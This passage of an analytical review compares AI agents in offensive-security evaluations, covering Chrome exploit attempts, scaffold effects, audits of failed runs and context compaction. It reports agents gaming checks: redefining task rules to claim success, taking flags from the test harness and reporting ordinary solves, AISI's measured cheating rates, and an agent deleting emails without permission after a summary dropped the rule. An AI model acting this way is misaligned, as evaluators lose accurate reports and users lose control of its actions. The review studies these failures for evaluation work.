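When one model filled both roles, Opus 5 did best, with a precision of about 95% and an average F1 of about 80%, which implies a recall of roughly 69%. DeepSeek V4 Pro found many vulnerabilities but also reported many that weren't real. GPT-5.6 Terra came last, mainly because it missed too many vulnerabilities.

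Combining the findings of all three runs raised Opus 5's F1 to about 90%, because each run added real vulnerabilities and few false ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score fell because its false reports also accumulated. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained a lot, which suggests that they find different vulnerabilities in each run. Repeated runs of a model that reports many findings, often false ones, therefore help only if someone can check the extra reports with little effort.

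Ethiack then kept Opus 5 as the planner and tried five other models as executors. The gaps between them shrank considerably, and Terra improved the most. Ethiack concludes that planning had held the weaker models back. The result is consistent with that, but the gaps would have narrowed somewhat anyway because every pair now shared one strong model. Ethiack doesn't report a test with a weak planner and Opus 5 as the executor, which would show how much each role contributes.

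No pair beat Opus 5 working alone. Pairs with Kimi K3 or Terra as the executor came within a few F1 points of it at roughly half the cost. A customer might therefore prefer a good planner with a cheaper executor, even if a single strong model scores higher.

### Two attempts on Chrome

Hacktron, a company that uses AI to look for vulnerabilities in software, has published accounts of two attempts to get models to exploit the Chrome browser. *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026) describes a week's work, mostly with Opus 4.6. The model produced a working exploit for an outdated version of Chrome, but only after 27 failed approaches and about 20 hours of human help.

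Humans mostly helped Opus 4.6 get out of dead ends. The model guessed at facts it could have checked, and once stuck, it usually stayed stuck. In one case it changed the rules of the task to claim success. Opus 4.6 tried many things but wasted much of that effort because it didn't test its assumptions first, so these habits don't amount to a simple preference for speed.

Three months later, Hacktron tested GPT-5.6 Sol, in its Medium and Ultra configurations, and xAI's Grok 4.5 on a more recent version of Chrome. Pedhapati, Hacktron's chief technology officer, reports in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* that Sol Ultra completed the exploit with limited guidance. It usually read the source code and ran a small test before relying on an assumption. When the evidence counted against an idea, it went back to another one.

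| | Opus 4.6, mostly | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | One week | Three days |
| Total tokens | 2.33 billion | 2.10 billion |
| Cost in tokens | $2,283 | $1,597 |
| Human help | About 20 hours | "Limited nudges" |

Sol Ultra used both broad search and careful steps. It started 74 more sessions of the same model as sub-agents and gave them large parts of the task. These sub-agents wrote about two thirds of the output. The main agent increasingly planned the work, rejected wrong results and combined the parts that passed its checks. Counting all of Sol Ultra's actions would suggest a broad search, though one sub-agent's record might look like precise, patient work.

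Pedhapati advises against giving such parts to a smaller model, because its mistakes become false assumptions for the main agent. This seems to conflict with Ethiack's use of cheaper executors, but the tasks may explain the difference. In a test that counts separate vulnerabilities, a wrong finding may add only one false report, but in a long exploit, every later step that depends on it may fail.

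The two accounts are not a controlled comparison, because the browser version, set-up and amount of guidance all differed, and each describes a single success. The comparison between the two configurations of Sol is closer, since they had the same task. Sol Medium kept returning to approaches that had already failed, so a model's working style can depend on its configuration. But Pedhapati stopped Sol Medium after 430 million tokens, about a fifth of what Sol Ultra used, and it might have recovered if the run had continued.

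### Where a working style comes from

No developer's models have kept to one style. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 took large actions and its successor took small ones, in the same scaffold and on the same applications. OpenAI's GPT-5 also took large actions. A claim that Claude is precise and GPT is fast, or the reverse, would therefore not hold across versions.

Some differences do come from the models themselves, however. Erdem ran each of four older models 100 times with the same instructions against the same server. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini, also had the same sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. GPT-4o-mini followed 98 different strategies in its 100 runs and fully exploited the server in 56. Gemini followed 48 strategies and succeeded in 85 runs. Varied attempts were no advantage on an easy target with known weaknesses, but they might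 help more on a target where the obvious attack fails.

A prompt can change how some models work, but others respond little. Irregular told several Claude models to run many exploratory commands in each turn. Opus 4 did so and gathered more information about its target in fewer turns. Sonnet 3.7, given the same instruction, typically ran only two or three simple commands. XBOW wanted larger actions from Opus 4.7, but even at the highest effort setting, the model's actions remained far smaller than those of other models. Ziegler had just begun testing a prompt that asked for more ambitious steps and had no results yet.

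The scaffold strongly affects how long an agent works and how well it does. *Cyber Model Arena*, a benchmark from the cloud security company Wiz, runs the same models in several coding scaffolds. Most of its 257 tasks involve finding a vulnerability in source code. The table gives the overall score and average time for three models.

| Model | Claude Code | Gemini CLI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
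| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6%, 8.2 min | 26.2%, 3.7 min | 36.8%, 4.9 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7%, 8.9 min | 47.0%, 7.3 min | 15.5%, 3.5 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.6%, 2.4 min | 7.2%, 2.6 min | 12.2%, 4.6 min |

Opus 4.6 ran more than twice as long in Claude Code as in Gemini CLI, Google's scaffold, and scored nearly twice as high. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Opus by 21 points in Gemini CLI but trailed it by 21 points in OpenCode, a third-party scaffold. An evaluator who used only one scaffold could have ranked either model higher, depending on the scaffold.

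The model still affects speed when the scaffold is the same. In Claude Code, GPT-5.2 worked for less than a third as long as Opus 4.6. Wiz measures minutes rather than action size, so its figures can be used to compare speed but not precision. Opus 4.7 averaged 9.2 minutes per task in Claude Code, so its small actions evidently don't guarantee a quick run.

Scaffolds also differ in how many actions they have a model take. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) compares several on hacking challenges. One averaged 801 tool calls for each hard target it solved and earned an overall score of 28, while two others scored 88 and 83 with a moderate number of calls. On harder challenges, most scaffolds made more attempts of the same kind instead of changing their methods.

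The best-supported view is that a model's style depends on its version, configuration and scaffold. XBOW's comparison of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 is strong evidence that the version matters, because the company changed little else. It doesn't show how either version would behave in another company's scaffold.

### Real systems and newer models

AISI has tested several leading models on a real system, a separate copy of its own cloud research platform. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that the models had different strengths and suited different ways of working. This supports the idea that one ranking isn't enough, but the paper gives no figures for individual models, so it doesn't show which model to use for which task.

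The results also depended on how AISI used the models. When models only reviewed the source code, they produced the most reports of serious problems. Many were exaggerated or harmless, and engineers spent so much time checking them that this method took the most work overall, even though it was the easiest to start. Agents that could act on the live system, whether alone or with a person approving each action, found a hidden five-step route to other users' data. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens.

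Another drawback of broad trial is that it can attract attention on a real system. A basic commercial alarm system detected none of the agents' activity, but AISI's more advanced monitoring flagged some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other accounts' permissions. XBOW's limits on actions, tokens or money don't measure this risk, because a script that tries fifty things counts as one action in such a test, even though a monitoring system may record fifty suspicious events.

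In November 2026, the Israeli company A Security released the newest comparison of many models in one scaffold. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes the results. Seven models, with three runs each, investigated the same 100 leads in purpose-built web applications that each contained 14 vulnerabilities. The table shows the four models for which the article gives the most detail.

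| Model | Found per run | Found across three runs | Cost per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93% | Below 100% | $0.81 |
| GLM-5.3 | 86% | 100% | $10.49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86% | 93% | $9.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | Below 100% | $31.85 |

The leading scores of 93% and 86% differ by only one vulnerability, 13 versus 12 out of 14. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most consistent, while GLM-5.3 missed more in a single run but found them all over three. A customer who can afford only one run might choose differently from one who can afford several. The costs exclude parts of the scan such as finding the leads, and A Security didn't calculate every model's price in the same way.

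DeepSeek's model also reported findings outside its assignment most often, on at least 4.5% of leads, compared with less than 2.5% for the others. The extra findings might be useful to an attacker, but a company that hires a tester might object to them, because an agent that leaves its assigned lead could touch systems it has no permission to test.

There is much less evidence on the working style of OpenAI's Astra models. XBOW's *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026) compiles comparisons from the first half of 2026, which predate these models. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on long attack scenarios was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Astra's successful runs cost substantially less at the same price per token, so they used fewer tokens, but Irregular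 doesn't report the number or size of its actions.

OpenAI likewise describes Astra as much more token-efficient than GPT-5.6 Sol and reports a perfect score on ExploitBench. Fewer tokens don't necessarily mean less time, however. Endor Labs, a software security company, found that Astra took longer than both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, but it tested secure programming rather than exploitation, so the result doesn't show that Astra is slower at attacks. The best description of how Astra conducts an attack is still AISI's account of its experiments on Zero Energy, which Help Net Security quotes.

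None of these comparisons includes Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. Safeguards may make such tests harder for outside firms. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic blocks penetration testing and exploit generation in Opus 5 and avoided training the model directly on offensive cyber tasks. Ethiack nevertheless ran Opus 5 as a penetration tester and doesn't explain what access it had. If a safeguard blocks some of a model's actions, the model may look cautious and change course often in the session record, even though it would have worked differently without the safeguard.

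## Reading the transcripts: where runs stall and what scores hide

A transcript is the full log of a run, with every command, every result and whatever reasoning the model wrote down. It can show that one failed agent never noticed the flaw while another had a nearly complete attack but made a mistake in the last request. It also shows whether a successful agent exploited the intended flaw or got the flag some other way.

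### An audit of web attacks

Koyalwar, a researcher at the security company ProjectDiscovery, read runs to see where they stall and what their scores hide. Underhill (2026) covered his conference talk about them in August in *BSides 2026*. In *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar explains that he started with 60 vulnerable web applications and discarded six broken ones, leaving 54. The agents received no source code or hints, only a short instruction that amounted to "hack this website". Each deployment had a new flag, so a model could not have memorized it.

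He tested Anthropic's models up to Opus 4.8 and four open-weight models: Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Anthropic's more capable Mythos and Fable models refused the work, even after he went through the company's verification process. He left out other companies' leading models because he had not seen them perform as well as the Opus models. That reason is hard to reconcile with XBOW's tests, where GPT-5.5 missed fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6.

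Human testers learn to map a site, list its possible weaknesses, and then attack. The models mostly skipped the first two stages. In most successful runs, the model guessed the exact type of flaw from how a page behaved and tested for it at once. The guesses were usually right, and guessing took less time and money than a systematic search would have.

An agent that guesses correctly at the start needs few actions whatever its working style, which complicates the comparison between precise and broad styles. A low action count may therefore reflect good recognition of familiar flaws, and the same agent might need far more actions on a target unlike anything in its training data.

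Koyalwar also read 54 failed runs by hand. The study also had 54 targets, but that is a coincidence. In one run, the agent failed to find the flaw. In 46 (85%), it attacked the right flaw but didn't finish. He does not explain the remaining seven. He writes that a more methodical search would not have rescued 53 of the runs, but his breakdown supports this for only 46.

### The gap between knowing and doing

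Koyalwar concludes that the models usually knew what to do and failed to do it. He gives three examples:

- One agent named the flaw and the right method three times over 40 turns, but did something else each time.
- Another worked out the whole attack chain correctly and then failed because of a formatting slip in a request.
- A third read the correct host name in a file, then contacted the wrong host 24 times in a row.

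Each failure could have come from lost context, weak execution or bad luck. The first two resemble AISI's explanations for stalls on its ranges, which are that an agent loses track of what it has found or can't carry out a step it has identified. If it was bad luck, another run of the same model might have succeeded.

The wrong host name looks like lost context, but the agent might have remembered the name and failed to notice which address its command contained. The formatting slip looks like weak execution, but it was mostly bad luck if the model formats such requests correctly nine times out of ten. Lost context, weak execution or bad luck could each explain why the agent never tried a method it had named, and so could poor judgement about what to try first.

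Koyalwar could not determine how many of the 46 unfinished attacks failed because the model lacked the ability to execute them, and how many failed because the model had the ability but didn't show it in that run or within the turns it was given. He measured the split in two ways, and the results differed by a factor of about five. For example, if one method attributed 8 of the attacks to missing ability, the other would attribute 40. His solve rates are therefore minimum estimates of what the models can do, and how far they fall short is unknown.

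An evaluator could learn more by restoring the target and the agent's history to the moment before the mistake and letting the model continue several times. A model with a 30% chance of success from that point would succeed at least once in five continuations about 83% of the time. If all five failed, restarting from a short summary, as suggested earlier for GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones, could help separate lost context from weak execution.

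### How much of failure is chance

*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) ran each agent three times on each of 30 web challenges, which gives a rough idea of how much chance affects the results. GPT-5 in a simple scaffold solved 19 challenges at least once but only 12 in all three runs. It failed 45 of its 90 runs, and 12 of those failures (27%) were on challenges it solved in another run.

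Adding a planner and an evaluator, two more instances of the model that draw up a plan and check each proposed action, made the agent more consistent but did not increase the number of challenges it could solve. It still solved 19 challenges at least once, but the number solved in all three runs rose from 12 to 16. Only 4 of its 37 failed runs were on challenges it solved in another run. Three runs are too few to identify a challenge that an agent solves one time in ten, so the true share of failures due to bad luck is probably higher, with or without the additions.

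Bouchari and colleagues disagree with Koyalwar about where runs fail. They solved all 30 challenges themselves, so they could check whether the planner had identified the right vulnerability. It missed the vulnerability in 7 of the 11 challenges the agent failed. In the other four, the agent failed at execution, but three of these required a web browser, which it didn't have, so those three are weak evidence about the model's skill.

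The two studies use different models and challenges, and GPT-5 is about a year older than the newest models in Koyalwar's audit. The studies may also differ in what counts as recognition. A planner has to name the vulnerability in advance, whereas an agent that tries several possibilities during a long run may attack the right one without knowing it was right. Koyalwar's figure of one discovery failure in 54 is therefore weak evidence that models have stopped missing flaws in general, although the models at least reached the right flaw nearly every time on his targets.

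The length of the task probably matters too. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* describes 200 failed runs that two researchers classified. Better tools or documentation resolved 68% of the failures on web tasks of one to three steps, but on a simulated company network where an attack needed five to ten steps, 79% persisted despite better tools. Of the 200 runs, 26% failed because of a missing tool or incorrect syntax and 18% because the agent forgot what it had found. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but newer models may well show the same shift from faulty execution to faulty planning on longer tasks.

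### Holding the evidence without using it

In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) used three public practice machines to try to separate lost memory from weak planning. They compared Kimi K2.5 in an older scaffold, where a person typed in the agent's commands, with Claude Opus 4.8 in a newer autonomous one. Opus solved all three machines in every valid run. Kimi solved the easiest every time but stalled on the other two after completing 7 to 9 of 14 subtasks.

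The researchers then gave both agents notes on what they had already explored. The notes didn't improve the results, but this hardly tested memory. Opus never repeated a task it had already done, so there was no forgetting to correct, and the researchers tried Kimi's notes only on the machine it already solved.

The transcripts of Kimi's three stalled runs show that the agent kept trying variations of a failed tactic, even though it had information that pointed to a way forward. In one run, the agent also seemed to forget its earlier work, analysing the same evidence again as though for the first time. But that run ended when the agent misread a clue it had recovered, a mistake that more memory would not have fixed.

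On a longer task, Claude Opus 5 never gained access to the target, although Lovelace and colleagues gave it up to 60 decisions in each of three runs. It spent nearly all of its tasks exploring and testing the same two services, and the final records of two runs contain no attempt at exploitation. In Koyalwar's failed runs, by contrast, the agents usually attacked the right flaw but couldn't complete the attack.

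Because Opus 5 never repeated a task with the same objective, the researchers blame its planning more than its memory. That is plausible but not certain, because the planner saw only a small selection of the stored findings at each decision. It could have failed to connect an early finding with a later one without ever repeating a task.

### How a run ends and why it fails

How a run ends is easy to record but can be a poor guide to the cause. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran nine models in the same scaffold on 88 challenges in reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. Attackers need this skill, but it is not a complete attack. The researchers scored each run on eight stages, from first inspection of the program to the correct flag. The table shows four of the models.

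| Model | Challenges solved | Average share of stages reached | Most common end of a failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.4% | 56.3% | Budget exhausted (85%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.1% | 61.3% | Budget exhausted (95%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.8% | 56.2% | Budget exhausted (73%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 44.7% | 62.1% | Gave up (98%) |

GPT-5.3-Codex reached the most stages of the nine models but solved the fewest challenges. It used the tools well and wrote working scripts, but in the transcripts the researchers checked by hand, it often failed to turn the results into a flag. Opus 4.7 solved the most challenges while reaching fewer stages than most of the others. Partial credit therefore doesn't always measure closeness to success. On easy challenges, successful agents often took a shortcut past several stages, while failed ones worked through them and got stuck.

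Nearly all of GPT-5.3-Codex's failed runs ended when it gave up. When Benkraouda and colleagues told it to keep going, it solved only 10% to 15% of the challenges it had previously abandoned. With the budget raised from $3 to $5 per challenge, Opus 4.7 solved 14% of the challenges it had failed. These gains may be partly due to chance, because a second attempt under the old limits would also have solved some of the challenges. The models mostly gave up or ran out of money because they were stuck, which also limits what can be concluded from XBOW's findings on when models give up.

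On the harder challenges, successful and failed runs looked similar until the agent had to identify what the program was computing. Agents identified it in 76% of successful runs and 46% of failed ones. Successful agents then started building a solution, while failed ones repeated commands and analysed the program again. Koyalwar's diagnosis that models know what to do would not fit here, because the agents lacked understanding.

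### Different readers, different causes

Koyalwar read his failed runs alone, so his classification depends on one person's judgement. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such judgements can vary. The researchers gave five language models the same transcripts of attacks on a simulated company network and asked each to choose the main cause of difficulty from seven categories. The transcripts came from four models, and the researchers selected the best run available in each setting.

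At least four of the five judges agreed in 12 of the 23 cases. In the other 11, removing one judge could have changed the most common answer or produced a tie. Even a diagnosis the judges agreed on could be wrong, since they may make the same mistakes and no human expert checked their choices.

Part of the disagreement probably arises because several things can go wrong in the same run. An agent may start with an untested assumption, issue a faulty command and then accept a misleading sign of success. Depending on the setting, 72% to 100% of judgements also found that the scaffold (the software around the model) or its automatic checks had contributed to the failure. A failure can therefore look like the model's fault when a different scaffold might have caught it.

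The judges mostly agreed on some individual diagnoses. In one setting where the models had to plan everything themselves, all five judges found that Gemini 3 Pro had relied on passwords it had never obtained, and four found that Claude Opus 4.5 had collected useful login data but never used it. The second case resembles Koyalwar's gap between knowing and doing, although one selected run per model is too little to call either pattern typical.

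### Open and closed models in the audit

Together, the four open-weight models Koyalwar tested solved 52 of the 54 targets, and the closed Anthropic models solved 48. Kimi K3 alone solved 45 of the 52, and the other three open models solved the other seven. Koyalwar declined to rank the two groups because changes to his scaffold alone moved the results by more than the four-target gap between them.

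That decision is sensible even without the scaffold problem. In the most lopsided case, the open models solved everything the closed ones did and four more targets. If each of those four was equally likely to be solved by either group alone, the same group would solve all four about one time in eight.

A group's total also rises with the number of models and runs counted, so Kimi K3's 45 and the closed group's 48 are not comparable. The models within a group can differ more than the groups do. In one family that Koyalwar doesn't name, the smaller model solved 32 targets and the larger one 26.

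Cost didn't follow the division between open and closed models either. Running Kimi K3 on all 54 targets cost $24.09, or about 54 cents per target solved. Running the cheapest model Koyalwar tested on the same targets cost less than a dollar. Across both groups, the most expensive setup cost about a hundred times as much as the cheapest.

### Solutions nobody intended

Koyalwar checked how the agents had obtained their flags and found that they had left the intended path in half of the solves. He adds that 27% "found a genuinely different exploit", but it is unclear whether he means 27% of all solves or of the half that left the path.

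These solves don't all have the same value as evidence. An agent that finds a different exploit has shown skill, but six challenges had design mistakes that let agents get the flag without exploiting anything, so solving those shows almost nothing. They may be the same six that Koyalwar discarded as broken, in which case they don't affect his coverage figures. If they are among the 54 usable targets, they make up 11% of that set.

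In some runs, the agent took the flag from the test system instead of from the target. Koyalwar checked part of the data for this and found that about a quarter of those runs got the flag through some side route. One agent had the intended attack working by turn 6, then got the flag another way at turn 11. Its final report described an ordinary solve, so neither the report nor the score showed the other route.

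Unintended solutions can distort comparisons by raising some models' scores more than others. Suppose two models each solve 60% of the targets, but half of one model's solves are unintended, compared with a tenth of the other's. Their rates on the intended flaws would be 30% and 54%. The effect was smaller in ExploitGym, where the stricter count turned a near tie between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 into a clear lead.

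### Broken rules

Some unintended solutions also break the rules of the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by an action outside the task's scope or forbidden by its rules. The term doesn't imply an intention to deceive. All five models that AISI examined on its cyber tasks attempted to cheat in some runs.

AISI gives the rates in a chart, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists them. The intervals below assume 475 runs per model, the figure in The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

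| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11.3–17.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 9.9–15.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 8.8–14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 6.8–12.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 5.7–10.6% |

The difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably not due to chance, but most models with neighbouring rates are too close to rank. The intervals may be too narrow, because attempts could cluster on a few tasks. AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and its rate, and suspects that each developer's training methods matter more.

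The rates are minimums because the automated monitor that searched the transcripts, itself a language model, may have missed some attempts. AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the monitor may have missed more attempts by those two models.

The table counts attempted cheats, many of which may have failed. AISI also reads the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand and, to the best of its knowledge, none of those results includes a successful cheat. An evaluator who skipped that review could rank the models wrongly. On AISI's expert tasks, GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview by 2.8 percentage points, and their rates of attempted cheating differed by 3.6 points. If every attempt had succeeded and counted as a solve, that difference alone could have produced the lead.

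Faulty tasks can also raise the rate. AISI's most striking case occurred on a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, and Koyalwar saw agents turn to the test system most often when a challenge had no solution. A model's rate on one benchmark may therefore reflect how many of its tasks were broken.

Asking the model afterwards is not a reliable substitute for reviewing the transcripts, because the models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

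### What closed models don't show

Reading a model's reasoning can help explain a failure or an unintended solution, but how much of it a researcher can see depends on the model. Koyalwar reports that he could read the open-weight models' full reasoning, but for the closed models he had only a summary that left out most of what he needed. As a result, he often couldn't tell why a closed model acted as it did.

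This may bias his finding about the gap between knowing and doing. An agent counts as knowing a method if it names the method somewhere in the transcript. An open model that writes out every idea has more chances to name a method than a closed model whose summary omits the ideas it didn't pursue. The gap could therefore look wider in open models even if it were the same in both.

Even full access to a model's reasoning doesn't always explain its actions, because the model may act without writing down a reason. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of the actions that AISI classified as cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. Researchers can see commands and their results for both open and closed models, so they can compare what agents did more reliably than why they did it.

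## Keeping track of findings when a session outgrows the context window

The token budget for one run on The Last Ones is 500 times the size of a 200,000-token context window. The scaffold has to shorten the history long before the run ends, and the agent can continue the attack only if it can still access the information it needs.

An agent has to keep track of the flaws it has found, the access it has gained, the attempts that failed, and the task's limits on its actions. If it loses a password, it may have to repeat hours of work or abandon the attack chain. If it loses its record of failures, it will waste tokens on ideas it has already ruled out. If it forgets which systems are off limits, it may even make faster progress by breaking the rules, and a score based on completed steps won't reflect the violation.

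Some of this information is also harder to shorten. A password with one wrong character is useless, so a summary must copy it exactly. A rough description of a failed attempt is often enough, but after a day's work there may be thousands to describe.

### Three ways to lose a finding

Sometimes the text is still in the context but the model doesn't use it, as may have happened with the agent that named the right method three times without trying it. In other cases, a summary has left the finding out. A summary can also keep a finding that has gone out of date, such as a password that an administrator has since changed, or a note that a server is unreachable when the agent has since opened a route to it.

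A larger context window delays the need for a summary, but it doesn't correct outdated information and may make the model more likely to overlook what the window contains. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) points out that models reason less well as their input grows, an effect called context rot.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest which emails in an inbox to delete, but to delete nothing until told. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, obeyed in all 100 sessions until the scaffold summarized the history. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them.

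The summary omitted the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (37%). It deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule (8%). Omission therefore explains most of the violations, but the agent still broke the rule in 13 of 100 sessions when the researchers repeated it in the first message after the summary. The sessions came from 20 starting points with five follow-up messages each, so they are not 100 independent tests.

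Keeping the whole history in context may not be enough either. In a larger experiment, Wang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b questions with two possible answers, only one of which followed a particular rule. The model chose that answer 46% of the time when it had never seen the rule, 65% when the rule was at the start of a 100,000-token history, and about 98% when the rule came right before the question, after a short summary.

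Stronger models can find information in much longer texts, at least when someone asks for it. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens long, and asked whether particular addresses were on it. With the whole list in context, it was wrong only 2% of the time. But an agent in the middle of an attack has to recognize, without being asked, that an earlier finding such as a password has become useful. A good result on a lookup test may therefore overstate how well a model uses its context.

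### How context compaction works

McFadyen and colleagues used the following procedure in their main experiment:

1. The scaffold keeps track of the number of tokens in the context.
2. When the number passes 130,000, about 65% of the smallest context window in the experiment, a model writes a summary of the earlier turns.
3. The summary replaces those turns.
4. The agent continues from the summary, and the context grows until it passes 130,000 tokens again.

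The next summary covers a context that includes the previous one, so a detail the first summary left out is lost unless the agent finds it again or has saved it elsewhere. The study's cyber results come from earlier AISI runs, which also used compaction under a similar protocol, though the trigger may not have been exactly 130,000 tokens.

A scaffold could avoid this build-up by rereading the full record each time, but that is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that Claude Fable 5 would need about 26 minutes and $13 to turn an 800,000-token history into a 100,000-token summary. Most agents therefore store the full record but give the model only the shortened version.

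Scaffolds also differ in what they shorten or remove. Codex has the model summarize the whole conversation and warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. Claude Code first uses methods that take less compute, such as compressing long command outputs, while the open-source scaffold OpenCode can remove the results of old tool calls. A study that runs each model in its developer's own scaffold therefore compares compaction methods as well as models.

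### Surviving repeated compaction

Suppose a context starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 tokens a turn. It reaches 130,000 tokens after 60 turns. Because the model rereads the context at every turn, the total use is about 60 times the average size of the context:

60 × (10,000 + 130,000) / 2 = 4.2 million tokens

A budget of 100 million tokens allows about 24 compactions if each one brings the context back to 10,000 tokens. If each compaction keeps a fact with probability *p*, the fact survives *n* compactions with probability *pⁿ*.

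| Chance of keeping the fact each time | Survives 12 compactions | Survives 24 compactions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 8% |
| 95% | 54% | 29% |
| 99% | 89% | 79% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

The middle column applies to a fact the agent learns halfway through the session, and the last column to one it learns at the start. An attack usually depends on several facts. If it needs five facts from the start of the session, and each compaction has a 99% chance of keeping each one, the chance that all five survive 24 compactions is only about 30%.

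The calculation assumes that every compaction is equally likely to lose the fact and that the losses are independent. It also assumes that the agent neither rediscovers the fact nor saves it in a file. Real agents can do both, so the table probably overstates the risk of losing facts that are easy to find again. It may also overstate the risk for facts that have already survived one compaction, because a detail that stands out in a short summary is easier to carry into the next one.

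The first compaction may be much more likely to lose some findings than the table suggests. A password for an unknown machine looks unimportant until the agent reaches that machine, and by then a summary may have left it out. The calculation also omits the tokens used for summarizing, but this error is minor, since reading 130,000 tokens 24 times adds about 3 million to the total.

### What summaries leave out

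Wang and colleagues measured how often a single compaction keeps a user's rule. They wrote 15 rules, such as an instruction to draft emails but not send them, and placed each one at the start of 150 long histories, 50 each from agents using tools, agents doing online research, and ordinary chats. They then compacted each history and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the rule was still there. Its judgements matched a human reader's in all 50 cases they compared.

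The table shows the share of rules that language models kept in their summaries. The "general" prompt is Anthropic's instruction to include anything helpful to the task. The "structured" prompt, which the agent OpenClaw uses, includes a section for the user's constraints and preferences.

| Summarizing model | Prompt | Tool use | Research | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | General | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
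| Qwen3-30B-A3B | General | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Structured | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Structured | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The average across everything the researchers tested was 17%, including two methods that don't write summaries and kept almost nothing. One of them retains only the last five turns, so it had little chance of keeping a rule from the first message. The open-weight summarizers in the table averaged 9%, and GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50%. That comparison is only approximate because GPT-5.4-mini was given histories of 220,000 tokens instead of 100,000 and had fewer tests.

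On average, compaction made a 100,000-token history 182 times shorter. Summaries of longer histories were only slightly longer, so they had less room for each detail. With gpt-oss-120b and the structured prompt, the share of rules that survived in the tool-use histories fell from 59% at 50,000 tokens to 36% at 100,000.

Compacting earlier may not preserve a rule any better over a long session, because an agent that compacts at 50,000 tokens has to compact at least twice as often. If each compaction keeps a rule 59% of the time, two keep it 35% of the time, which is no better than the 36% for a single later compaction. Wang and colleagues didn't test repeated compaction, so this comparison assumes that the second compaction is as likely to keep the rule as the first.

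Summaries were most likely to lose information from early in the session. In the 100,000-token tool-use histories, the same summarizer kept 36% of rules from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message. The researchers think a rule survives more often when it is close to the request for a summary. If the same is true of findings, an agent is most likely to lose the task's instructions and its first discoveries, which it may still need at the end of an attack chain.

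Repeating a rule helped, but most of the gain came within the first ten repetitions. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 real constraints from software projects, which the coding agent sometimes restated while working. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5% of these constraints, compared with almost none of the inserted rules, though no method preserved more than 28.6%. A hacking agent might protect its main findings in the same way by restating them regularly.

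None of these experiments involved exploitation, so they don't measure how often a model would lose track of a vulnerability it had found. The models were prompted to write a summary that lets the work continue, so a flaw that the agent is trying to exploit would probably be kept more often than a side rule about emails. The results apply more directly to the limits of a security test, such as a list of systems that the agent must not touch. Some of the rule-breaking that evaluators find in long runs could come from a summary that omitted such a limit. A reader could check the transcript to see whether the limit was still in the model's context when it broke the rule.

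### How short a summary can be

Even an ideal summary has a minimum length. Tirmazi and colleagues describe compaction as a one-way message between two people. The sender sees the whole history and writes a message of limited length. The receiver must answer a question using only that message, and the sender doesn't know the question in advance. An attacking agent has the same difficulty when it summarizes its work on one machine without knowing which details will matter on the next.

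The researchers prove that the shortest compacted context that keeps errors below a given rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that would do so. This lets them apply known results about communication to AI agents. For example, suppose an agent has to recognize every item on a list of *N* arbitrary items and can wrongly accept at most a share *ε* of other items. The worst case requires at least

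*N* log₂(1/*ε*) bits

For 15,000 items and an error rate of 1%, that is about 100,000 bits, or 12,500 characters of ordinary text at eight bits each.

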